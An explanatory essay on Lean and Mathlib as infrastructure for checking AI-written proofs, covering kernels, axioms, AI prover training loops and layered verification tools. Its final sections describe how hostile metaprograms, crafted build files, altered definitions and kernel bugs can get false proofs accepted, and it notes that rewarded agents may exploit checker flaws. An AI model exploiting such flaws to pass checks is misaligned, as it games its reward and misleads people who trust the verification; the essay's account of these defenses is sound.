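# Lean, Mathlib and the institutions of formal mathematics as infrastructure for verifying AI

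## What Lean and Mathlib are

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step. Mathlib is the mathematical library that a mostly volunteer community has built in Lean, and new proofs in Lean normally start from it.

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this code by hand, but AI systems now write much of it. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) recounts how Lean's users hurried in November to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

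### What a proof assistant does

The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that in practice it is a job for a computer. Most mathematicians who check proofs this way use Lean, though there are several older programs, among them Isabelle, HOL Light, Mizar and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official textbook by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, says the method can also verify that a piece of hardware or software meets its specification, meaning the formal statement of what it is supposed to do.

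A computer could add a million pairs of even numbers and get an even sum every time, but it would take a proof to show that this holds for every pair. Most software still ships on the strength of tests. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, opens his slides *The Lean Theorem Prover and the Formalization of Mathematics* (2025) by arguing that mathematics, software and AI too often rely on manual review or partial testing.

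Mathematicians check proofs through peer review. A referee reads the paper, fills in the skipped steps mentally and decides whether the argument is convincing. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls the result a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can verify everything that new work rests on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they respect. A formal proof removes the need to rely on them for correctness, but it doesn't show whether a result is interesting, which a referee must also judge. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who has edited a journal, points out in the same article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting.

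A chatbot's written proof is closer to a journal paper than to a formal proof, because it is prose that may contain a mistake anywhere and that somebody has to read. But a model can produce such papers much faster than people can referee them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with some Lean code attached. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. Three retractions are too few to draw conclusions from, but a sign error is the kind of mistake that a proof assistant rejects and a tired referee can miss.

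### One theorem, from statement to kernel

The claim about even numbers is small enough to follow all the way through. It comes from Lean's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the textbook. The version below has different names and a slightly different proof:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
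  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number `n` as even if there exists a `k` with `n = 2 * k`. The theorem takes two numbers, `m` and `n`, and the hypotheses `hm` and `hn`, which state that `m` and `n` are even. The colon at the end of that line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, `IsEven (m + n)`, and everything after `:=` is the proof.

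The notation `hm : IsEven m` illustrates the main idea of Lean, which is that a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Everything in Lean has a type. The number 1 has the type `Nat`, for natural number, and passing the text "two" to a function that expects a `Nat` causes a type error. Similarly, `hm` has the type `IsEven m`, which makes it a proof that m is even. Logicians call `IsEven m` a dependent type because it depends on the value `m`. Checking a proof therefore becomes the same sort of task as checking that a program never passes text where a number belongs.

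The word `by` introduces tactics, which are commands that each build part of the proof. While a person works, the editor displays the current goal after the symbol `⊢`, starting here with `⊢ IsEven (m + n)`. The first `obtain` uses the hypothesis that `m` is even to get a number `j` and the equation `m = 2 * j`, which it names `hj`. The second does the same for `n`, giving `k` and `hk`. The `exact` line gives `j + k` as the number whose double is `m + n`, which leaves one equation to prove, `m + n = 2 * (j + k)`. The tactic `rw`, short for rewrite, replaces `m` with `2 * j` and `n` with `2 * k`, then uses the library fact `Nat.mul_add` to multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are now `2 * j + 2 * k`, which completes the proof.

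None of this text reaches the final check in the form in which a person typed it. The elaborator, a large and untrusted part of Lean, first translates it into a much simpler core language, running the tactics as it goes and filling in whatever the author left out. Authors leave out a lot. When the textbook's authors have Lean print every hidden detail, a bare `0` turns into an expression that spells out the type of natural numbers, the raw digit, and the rule by which that digit counts as a natural number. What comes out at the end is the proof term, the complete low-level record of the proof. Without its bookkeeping, the term for this theorem has roughly the following shape:

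```
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun j hj =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun k hk =>
      Exists.intro (j + k) (...)))
```

This is a function that takes two numbers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. `Exists.elim` extracts the number from a proof of a "there exists" statement, and `Exists.intro` combines a number and a proof about it into a proof of a new "there exists" statement. The dots stand for the rewriting steps, written out as substitutions.

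Lean passes the proof term to the kernel, the small program that decides whether Lean accepts a proof. The kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the type in the theorem's statement. In the innermost line, `j + k` together with a proof of `m + n = 2 * (j + k)` has the type "there exists a number whose double is m + n", which is what `IsEven (m + n)` means once the definition is unfolded. The outer layers add "for all m and n, if both are even". The two types match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had written `j * k` instead of `j + k`, the `rw` step would have failed with an error. If a faulty tactic had produced some term anyway, the kernel would have rejected it because the types didn't match.

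Lean's designers built it so that reliable proof checking doesn't depend on the features that make Lean pleasant to use, which are large, complicated and always changing. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, traces this principle to the "de Bruijn criterion", which requires even the most elaborate proof search to end in a term that a small checker can check by itself. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same design in Rocq, an older relative of Lean. Lean's official kernel is a C++ program, but the core language is compact enough that other people can write independent kernels to recheck proofs exported from Lean. In December 2026, Breitner counted 36 checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares them. The extra checkers are useful because kernels can have bugs too, and researchers found some in several kernels during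 2026.

A participant in a discussion on Lean's Zulip, the chat service where its users meet, explained that it makes no difference how the elaborator arrives at a proof, but it has to translate the definitions and the theorem statement correctly. The kernel can confirm that the term proves the statement it received, but not that this is the statement the author intended.

### Axioms, sorry and metaprograms

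Every proof rests on something, and an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, all of which Lean's developers describe in Lean's *Axioms* as known to be consistent:

- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` governs quotients, the construction by which mathematicians treat different things as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. It guarantees that the things in question really do become equal.
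- `Classical.choice` yields an element of any type that has at least one, without specifying which. The familiar rule that every statement is either true or false depends on it.

Readers trained in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, lose nothing by moving to type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory related to Lean's, and translates that type theory back into set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets.

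Users may also declare their own axioms, which is risky. One line can declare a false axiom, and the next can use it to prove that 2 equals 5. Lean therefore provides the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by the other theorems it relies on.

The same command exposes unfinished proofs. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof is the word `sorry`. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, demonstrates it on the theorem 2 = 2. Typing `sorry` where the proof should go makes the goal disappear, as it would for any other goal, true or false. `sorry` relies on a further axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. Lean prints a warning where `sorry` appears, and a finished proof contains no `sorry`. But a theorem can earn the editor's check marks while a lemma it cites, perhaps in another file, still contains one. The axiom report for the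 theorem then lists `sorryAx`.

Tactics are a kind of metaprogram, a program that writes or transforms other code. Lean's users write their metaprograms in Lean itself. A metaprogram can be long, clumsy or buggy, because the term it produces must still pass the kernel. But Lean is very open, and a bad enough metaprogram can try to add a theorem without the kernel checking it. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* therefore recommends a separate tool that runs a finished file through the kernel again.

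### Origins and size

De Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research, and version 0.1 came out in June 2014. Hales credits him with persuading Microsoft to make the software open source. The first user was Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who ran a seminar on Lean in 2015 that Hales attended. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, one of Avigad's graduate students, and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, a separate mathematical library, from parts of Lean's core library.

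The split came in the same year as Lean 3, the first version that many mathematicians adopted and the first that let them define tactics and notation in Lean itself. By the summer of 2021, its users had confirmed the core of a complicated new proof for Peter Scholze, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, and *Nature* reported on it. De Moura's team began Lean 4 in 2018 and released it in September 2023. It was a rewrite, with about 90% of the system now in Lean's own language. Old code did not run on it, so the community had to port all of Mathlib, by then over a million lines, and finished in 2023.

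In October 2026 Hales put Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. A month earlier, Ullrich (2026) counted 8,312 modules, or files. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the library covers most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics. Coverage is thinner beyond that. In November 2026 the library still lacked definitions of most of the sporadic simple groups, the 26 exceptional objects that any statement of the classification of finite simple groups must mention.

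Mathlib is valuable because new mathematics builds on earlier results. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard tool in analysis, can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again, just as the theorem above cites `Nat.mul_add`. The library's definitions matter at least as much as its theorems, because human experts have already examined them. When a statement uses Mathlib's definition of a prime number or a manifold, a reader has less to check.

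The Lean FRO, a nonprofit Focused Research Organization that de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded in July 2023, develops Lean itself. The Simons Foundation describes this kind of organization as a cross between a startup and a university lab, funded by philanthropic grants and planned to last five years. The Mathlib community of mathematicians and computer scientists, mostly volunteers, writes the library, and its maintainers decide what goes in. The Mathlib Initiative, which launched in September 2025 with philanthropic funding, supports the library's upkeep.

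### Proofs from untrusted authors

The kernel checks a term against a statement, regardless of who or what wrote the term. This draws AI developers to Lean because anyone can check a proof without trusting its author.

The point has become pressing because formal proofs now take far less work to produce. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. It runs to 13 million lines, about five times the length of Mathlib. Nobody is likely ever to read it all, but people can still check it by compiling it, which is far less work than refereeing it. According to the Xena post, the blogger ran out of memory when first trying to compile the code, declined to vouch for it, and succeeded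 only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. For much everyday research this is a modest task. Taylor, by his own account the worst student in his Lean course, found that about ten hours of class time were enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He and his colleagues Liehr and Muñoz-Lahoz have since written *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a manual on using AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. They warn that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks. The Simons Foundation's article makes a stronger claim, that researchers can trust AI-generated proofs of lemmas without worrying about hallucinations or "slop".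 This is true of hallucinated steps if the kernel is sound, but it seems too generous about slop, since a correct proof can still be useless to the next person who has to build on it.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. De Moura gives the reason in a slide from *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*: "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." An agent that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its output can, in principle, gain as much from a flaw in the checker as from a proof.

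## Why AI developers chose Lean for theorem proving

A model that learns to prove theorems has to make an enormous number of attempts, and something has to grade them. Mathematicians are far too slow, but a proof assistant can do it without human help, which is the main reason AI developers took an interest in proof assistants. Isabelle, Rocq and Metamath (an older and very simple proof language) can grade proofs too, so automatic grading doesn't explain why developers settled on Lean.

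### The training loop

Most of the specialized provers of 2024 and 2025 learned in roughly the same way:

1. Formal statements go in. Some come from Mathlib, but most come from a language model that translates ordinary mathematics problems into Lean.
2. The prover, itself a language model, proposes a proof or the next step of one.
3. Lean runs the proposal and either accepts it or returns an error.
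4. Accepted proofs become reward or training data, and the improved prover goes back to the problems it could not solve before.

This is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes attempts, Lean scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to do what scored well.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) outlines the training loop of AlphaProof, the best-known example. People had written too little formal mathematics to train on, so DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. A Nature Asia press release (2025) on the journal article that later set out the full method gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, so the translator apparently produced many versions of each problem. Some were presumably mistranslated,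 but AlphaProof can still practice on them, because each is still either true or false and AlphaProof tries to disprove every statement as well as prove it.

DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt the method on a small scale and published everything, which makes the details easier to follow. At each step the model receives the current state, meaning the goals still open and the hypotheses available, and proposes several tactics. Lean runs each one immediately. For the theorem about even numbers in the previous section, the first step might look like this:

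```
state     hm : IsEven m,  hn : IsEven n  ⊢  IsEven (m + n)

tactic    exact hm                  error: wrong type, discarded
tactic    obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm      accepted, leads to a new state
tactic    obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn      accepted, leads to a new state
```

The search program keeps both accepted branches and spends more effort on whichever looks more promising. To guide this choice, the model also estimates how many more steps each state needs. DeepMind adapted this kind of search from AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go. Proof search has no opponent, but it must handle tactics that split a goal in two, such as induction, which leaves a base case and an inductive step. A state needs only one successful tactic, but a tactic succeeds only if the search can finish every state it leads to.

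The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree. Each tactic counts as one level, so the three-tactic proof about even numbers scores −3. Another proof might start with induction, then use two tactics for the base case and five for the inductive step. It contains eight tactics, but its longest branch has six, so it scores −6. This reward trains the model to write short proofs and to break problems into independent parts.

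A simple rule determines which theorems the model attempts next. After a set number of attempts, the rule lowers the weight of theorems the model has proved every time or not at all, so training concentrates on those the model proves only some of the time.

For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then generated variations of the problems and continued to train on them during the contest until it found full solutions. One problem took minutes and others took up to three days, whereas human contestants have nine hours for all six.

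### How later provers changed the loop

AlphaProof receives Lean's response after every tactic, whereas the model that Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* writes the whole proof before Lean checks any of it. To get the first training examples, they used a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan a proof in ordinary language and write the plan in Lean as a series of intermediate claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. A much smaller model then tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof. When it succeeded with all of them, the researchers combined the results into a complete proof and paired it with the original plan as a training example.

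Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for anything else. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, and Lean checked the resulting 8,192 proofs. The method compares the 32 attempts at a problem, so a problem on which all of them fail or all succeed gives no training signal. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that were hard but solvable for the model. They also found that the finished proofs often departed from the plan. Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not it follows the plan, so in the early steps of training they added a penalty for leaving out the planned claims.

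One wrong step can invalidate a long proof, so the ByteDance model described in *Seed-Prover* (2025) writes each intermediate claim as a separate lemma. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, the model can keep it and combine it with lemmas from other attempts. The later version in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) is an agent that searches the library for relevant theorems, runs numerical experiments in Python, and stores every lemma that compiles.

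*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system in which the start-up Harmonic combined most of these ideas. A language model drafts an informal proof, divides it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean, correcting them when Lean returns errors. A tree search like AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas. If the main theorem remains unproved, the language model revises the list of lemmas and the search starts again. The search also tries to prove the negation of each goal, which helps it abandon false lemmas. On hard problems, Harmonic retrains the model on its own failed and partial attempts. A separate program handles plane geometry outside Lean, as AlphaGeometry 2 did for DeepMind in 2024.

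The results below are historical. Two of them use miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from olympiads, school competitions and undergraduate courses, half of which developers reserve for testing. PutnamBench is a collection of past problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

| Prover | Date | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | July 2024 | 3 of 6 problems at the IMO; 28 of 42 points with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved a fourth |
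| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% of miniF2F's test problems; 49 of 658 problems on PutnamBench |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% of miniF2F's test problems |
| Aristotle | July 2025 | 5 of 6 problems at the IMO |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 11 of 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam |

AlphaProof's total was one point short of a gold medal. Harmonic's paper lists Seed-Prover's result at the 2025 IMO as gold, but de Moura's slides in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* list it as silver. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two newer systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, have since solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems.

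### Earlier work in other proof assistants

Researchers applied machine learning to several other proof assistants before Lean. Kripner and Straka credit Holophrasm, which worked in Metamath, with starting this kind of guided search. In 2019, Google researchers trained provers for HOL Light in an environment called HOList, and a Princeton group built CoqGym for Rocq. OpenAI's GPT-f, from 2020, also worked in Metamath. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an early system that planned a proof informally and then filled in the formal details, used Isabelle. Its approach became one of the main ideas in Lean provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Aristotle.

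These systems also did some things better than Lean. Metamath has so few rules that a checker fits in a few hundred lines of code. HOL Light has a simpler language, without Lean's elaborate machinery for inferring what an author left out. Rocq had formal proofs of the four-color and odd-order theorems, two of the most famous large formalizations, long before Mathlib existed. Isabelle has Sledgehammer, which sends a goal to outside automatic provers and rebuilds their answer as a proof that Isabelle can check. The Lean FRO did not add `grind`, a tactic with some of the same aims, until August 2025, after AlphaProof and Aristotle had achieved their medal-level results.

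Lean is also slow for a program that has to grade millions of attempts. Kripner and Straka had to run it on a pool of machines because it needs so much processor time. *h1* (2026) compares a prover of that name with a newer DeepMind system on six open problems posed by Paul Erdős. On one of the six, every attempt by h1 ran into Lean's time limits.

On technical merit alone, then, Lean wasn't the obvious choice around 2020.

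### What drew developers to Lean

OpenAI moved from Metamath to Lean before any Lean prover had won anything, so it can't have been imitating an earlier success. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces OpenAI's approach from GPT-f in Metamath to PACT, a project that moved it to Lean, and then to a training system built on lean-gym, OpenAI's software for running Lean from a program. One clear advantage of Lean over Metamath was its tactics, such as `ring`, which settles a whole class of algebraic equations in one step, so the model has fewer steps to find. But Isabelle also had powerful tactics, so this better explains why OpenAI left Metamath than why it chose Lean.

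*Tools.* LeanDojo, an open-source toolkit from 2023, extracts training data from Mathlib and lets a program run tactics one at a time. It records the goals at each step and the library facts each tactic uses, which a prover needs to learn to look things up. Pantograph gives a search program finer control over separate goals, and LeanInteract makes Lean available from Python. *LeanTree* (2025) argues that no outside group had openly reproduced a well-known tree-search prover from 2022 because tools and datasets were missing. The researchers then built the tools, extracted 92,927 structured proofs from Mathlib, and used them to train NanoProof. It solves 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. This is good evidence that tools cause progress within Lean, but much weaker evidence that they explain why developers chose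 it. Rocq had CoqGym four years before LeanDojo, and Kaiyu Yang led both projects. OpenAI wrote lean-gym because it had already decided to use Lean.

Having a benchmark does not seem to have been enough to attract developers to a proof system. miniF2F provides its problems in parallel in Lean, Metamath, Isabelle and HOL Light, but most of the later work used Lean, and researchers ported the Lean version to Lean 4 and corrected its errors. More recent collections, such as Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which gathers open problems, started out in Lean. Benchmarks seem to have followed developers to Lean at first and attracted more of them later.

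*The library.* Mathlib gives provers definitions and lemmas to build on. It is too small to have been the main source of training data for a system like AlphaProof, so DeepMind had to generate millions of statements. But a generated statement about manifolds needs a definition of a manifold, and Mathlib has one that fits with its other definitions. Harmonic reports that when a concept comes with only basic lemmas, its prover has to improvise the rest from long chains of simple steps, and that retraining during the attempt is invaluable for learning to do this. A richer library leaves less to improvise. It is less certain that the library decided the choice of Lean. The early benchmarks consisted largely of school mathematics, which needs little library, and Metamath also has one large integrated library. The argument is strongest for research mathematics, which provers reached only after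 most developers had already chosen a language.

Lean is also a programming language, which gave toolmakers a real reason to choose it. Kripner and Straka say that they relied heavily on being able to modify Lean from within Lean when they extracted their data. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2026) calls Lean the only tool that is both a serious programming language and a serious proof assistant. That is the opinion of Lean's creator, and users of Rocq and Isabelle also write programs in their systems. His evidence includes a ranking by the analyst firm RedMonk, based on GitHub projects and Stack Overflow activity, in which Lean is the only proof assistant with a respectable position. But AI developers add to those counts, so the ranking shows only a correlation and not that they chose Lean because it is a programming language.

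DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof names nine people who advised and contributed as Lean experts, and it thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible." Even allowing for the usual generosity of acknowledgments, nine specialists are a substantial contribution. DeepMind needed people who knew both the software and olympiad mathematics, and it could find them because Lean had a following among mathematicians. This is fairly direct evidence that Lean's community contributed to AlphaProof's success, although it doesn't show that Isabelle's community would have failed.

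Most developers who chose Lean after July 2024 probably did so because others already had. By 2025 the citation for a software award from ACM SIGPLAN, a professional society for programming-language researchers, called Lean "the de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematics. Newcomers seem to treat it as the default. Ren and colleagues name Isabelle and Coq beside Lean as systems with equally strict foundations, and then work in Lean. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) tests language models in Lean to determine which is best at formal proof in general. A start-up that wants to compare its prover with AlphaProof or Aristotle also has reason to use Lean, because both of those systems use it. This evidence is circumstantial, because the same pattern would appear if each company had weighed the options and independently preferred Lean.

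The most plausible history is that mathematicians came to Lean for Mathlib, a few AI laboratories followed them, and other AI developers followed those laboratories.

### General-purpose models take over

The special training described above is now much less important. AlphaProof's model has only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a current general-purpose model. The strongest provers are typically agents built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro, according to Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi worked on a 2026 DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that in AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini models edit a shared pool of unfinished Lean proofs and can call the original AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. *OEIS Open* tests models on conjectures about integer sequences using a far simpler agent that has little more than a command line, a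 text editor, Lean and Mathlib.

Numina-Lean-Agent, one of the two systems with a perfect score on the 2025 Putnam, is Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code with extra tools for Lean. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a team of agents formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems and proved 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Specialized products still exist, such as Mistral's Leanstral, an open-source agent for maintaining and extending large Lean projects.

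Ordinary users have noticed the same change. Liehr and colleagues had to design special workflows when they began formalizing their papers in February and March 2026. By November they considered these workflows largely unnecessary. They recommend a basic set of prompts for any paper that is under 150 pages and relies on nothing outside Mathlib.

AI companies now release Lean proofs with major results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, with a Lean proof, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared the same week. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid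 of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows modestly with the size of the grid, and the new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean versions, which anyone who can run Lean can check.

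### Whether the lead will last

If a general model can write Lean without special training, it may also be able to write other formal languages, and Lean would then lose much of its advantage. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, tested this with Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant. Megalodon has no counterpart to Mathlib, and a language model's training data would have contained very little Megalodon code.

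Urban gave ChatGPT 5.2 a standard topology textbook by James Munkres, a basic library of set theory and numbers, and a file of rules. Each time the model stopped, a script sent it the same short instruction, perhaps one or two thousand times. Between December 22, 2025 and January 4, 2026, the model wrote about 130,000 lines, using about $100 of a monthly subscription. The longest proof, for the main step of the Tietze extension theorem, took about 20 hours and 10,369 lines. Part of that work was wasted because the proof needs facts about infinite sums of functions, and Munkres introduces the relevant tools eight sections later. The model first wrote out the infinite construction term by term, reaching the twelfth term before it moved the missing tools forward and finished the proof. On another occasion, it discarded 9,000 lines of its own work.

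Urban concluded that formalization might become easy and common in 2026 whichever proof assistant people used. It has clearly become easy and common. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes Urban, is the best evidence that the choice of proof assistant doesn't matter. The team formalized the same book in Isabelle in 24 working days and fully proved all 806 results. The subscription cost about $160, though the same usage would have cost $8,895 at list prices. The paper reports that the Megalodon version still had significant gaps and was roughly twice as long.

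The choice of assistant therefore made some difference. Bryant and colleagues credit Isabelle's larger library and Sledgehammer, which let the language model plan a proof and leave the individual steps to automatic provers. But the Isabelle project also ran for longer, used Claude Opus 4.6 for its second half, and mostly skipped the exercises that Urban's included, which makes the two hard to compare. Isabelle also needed more supervision, because the model kept calling powerful tactics that ran for minutes without result. Megalodon was too simple to have this problem. Neither experiment included Lean, so they can't show where it would have ranked.

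They do show that a model can produce a great deal of formal mathematics in a system with few users. At Urban's pace, one subscription would be enough to produce as many lines as Mathlib contains, in about nine months. The result wouldn't be equivalent to Mathlib, because lines in different languages aren't comparable and much of Mathlib's value lies in definitions that experts have examined. When Bryant and colleagues reviewed the Isabelle code, they found that its definition of a topology was too weak, so that a set could count as open in a space that didn't contain it. The theorems were still correct, since each included the missing conditions as assumptions, but anyone who reused the definition without those conditions could make errors. The team estimates that an expert could clean up the code in days rather than weeks, which would be little work for a rival library if the estimate holds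 for larger projects.

Urban seems to be right about writing proofs, where the choice of proof assistant already matters less than it did in 2024. Lean's lead now depends more on how well others can check a finished proof. If a laboratory published a major theorem in Megalodon, few readers could tell whether the formal statement expressed the intended theorem, and there would be far fewer checkers than the three dozen written for Lean.

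## How a proof is checked, and how the checker has failed

Lean's kernel normally runs inside a larger program that also runs any code the proof's author has written. This hardly matters to mathematicians checking their own work, but it matters a great deal for a proof that an AI system wrote and nobody has read. Lean's reference manual therefore describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found ways to get past even the strictest check.

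### The layers of checking

When a Lean file compiles without errors, or the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem, the kernel has accepted the proof. This check catches ordinary mistakes and faulty tactics, but not a `sorry` or a false axiom in an imported file.

*The axiom report.* The command `#print axioms` exposes both of these. It also reveals native evaluation, a shortcut in which Lean compiles a calculation, runs it as a normal program and accepts the result without checking it in the kernel. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and external checkers can't repeat it. Since version 4.29, each such calculation has added its own axiom to the report. The report can still miss a theorem that a hostile metaprogram has added without a kernel check.

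The tool `lean4checker` reads the compiled files from a build and runs their contents through the kernel again, in a separate process from the author's metaprograms. This catches theorems that skipped the kernel the first time and bugs in how Lean keeps track of proofs that it checks in parallel. The tool assumes that the compiled files are well formed, but an attacker could craft one that isn't. Building a hostile project also runs its code, which could take over the computer before any check begins.

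*Comparison with a fixed statement.* Suppose a file changes the definition of `IsEven` from the first section so that every number counts as even, and then proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof is valid and would pass all the checks so far, but it's useless to anyone who wanted the real theorem. Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, guards against this. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file that contains the correct definition and the theorem's statement, with `sorry` where the proof should go. The prover submits a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, lists what happens next:

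1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the results as data.
2. It checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is identical in the two files. The altered `IsEven` fails here.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel.

Comparator never loads the compiled files into its own memory, because a maliciously crafted file could attack it there. But it depends on the sandbox, which has had at least one security hole. The recommended command works around the problem until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

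The AI researcher Jason Rute had proposed such a tool on Lean's Zulip in May 2025. He said that Lean should have an official checker for the statement, the axioms and the proof together, and that people should treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. The Lean FRO originally built Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public ranking of AI provers, now uses Comparator to verify every solution.

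Comparator also allows a challenge to contain a blank definition, which is useful when nobody knows whether a conjecture is true. The solver is supposed to fill in "true" or "false" and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. But a solver could fill in the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to look at the filled-in definition.

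All this takes time, which is a problem for anyone checking very large numbers of proofs. *verify proof* describes a faster checker from Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver. The checker relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly. The company warns that a creative adversary could get an invalid proof past it, and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code.

*Independent kernels.* By default, Comparator uses only Lean's own kernel, so a bug in that kernel can still let a false theorem through. It can also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey, the author of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, wrote in Rust. Lean's manual calls Comparator with external checkers the "gold standard." A false proof then gets through only if every kernel in use wrongly accepts it, or if it defeats the sandbox or Comparator itself.

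### The bugs of 2026

In March of the same year, before the trouble with Lean, people using Claude found bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant.

Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's kernel (#14484) that the developers fixed in a release on July 22. According to the release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from `False`, so people usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving it. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already cruder ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

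The next bug got past Comparator too. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. It has been open for nearly a century. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The project contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported bug #14576. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

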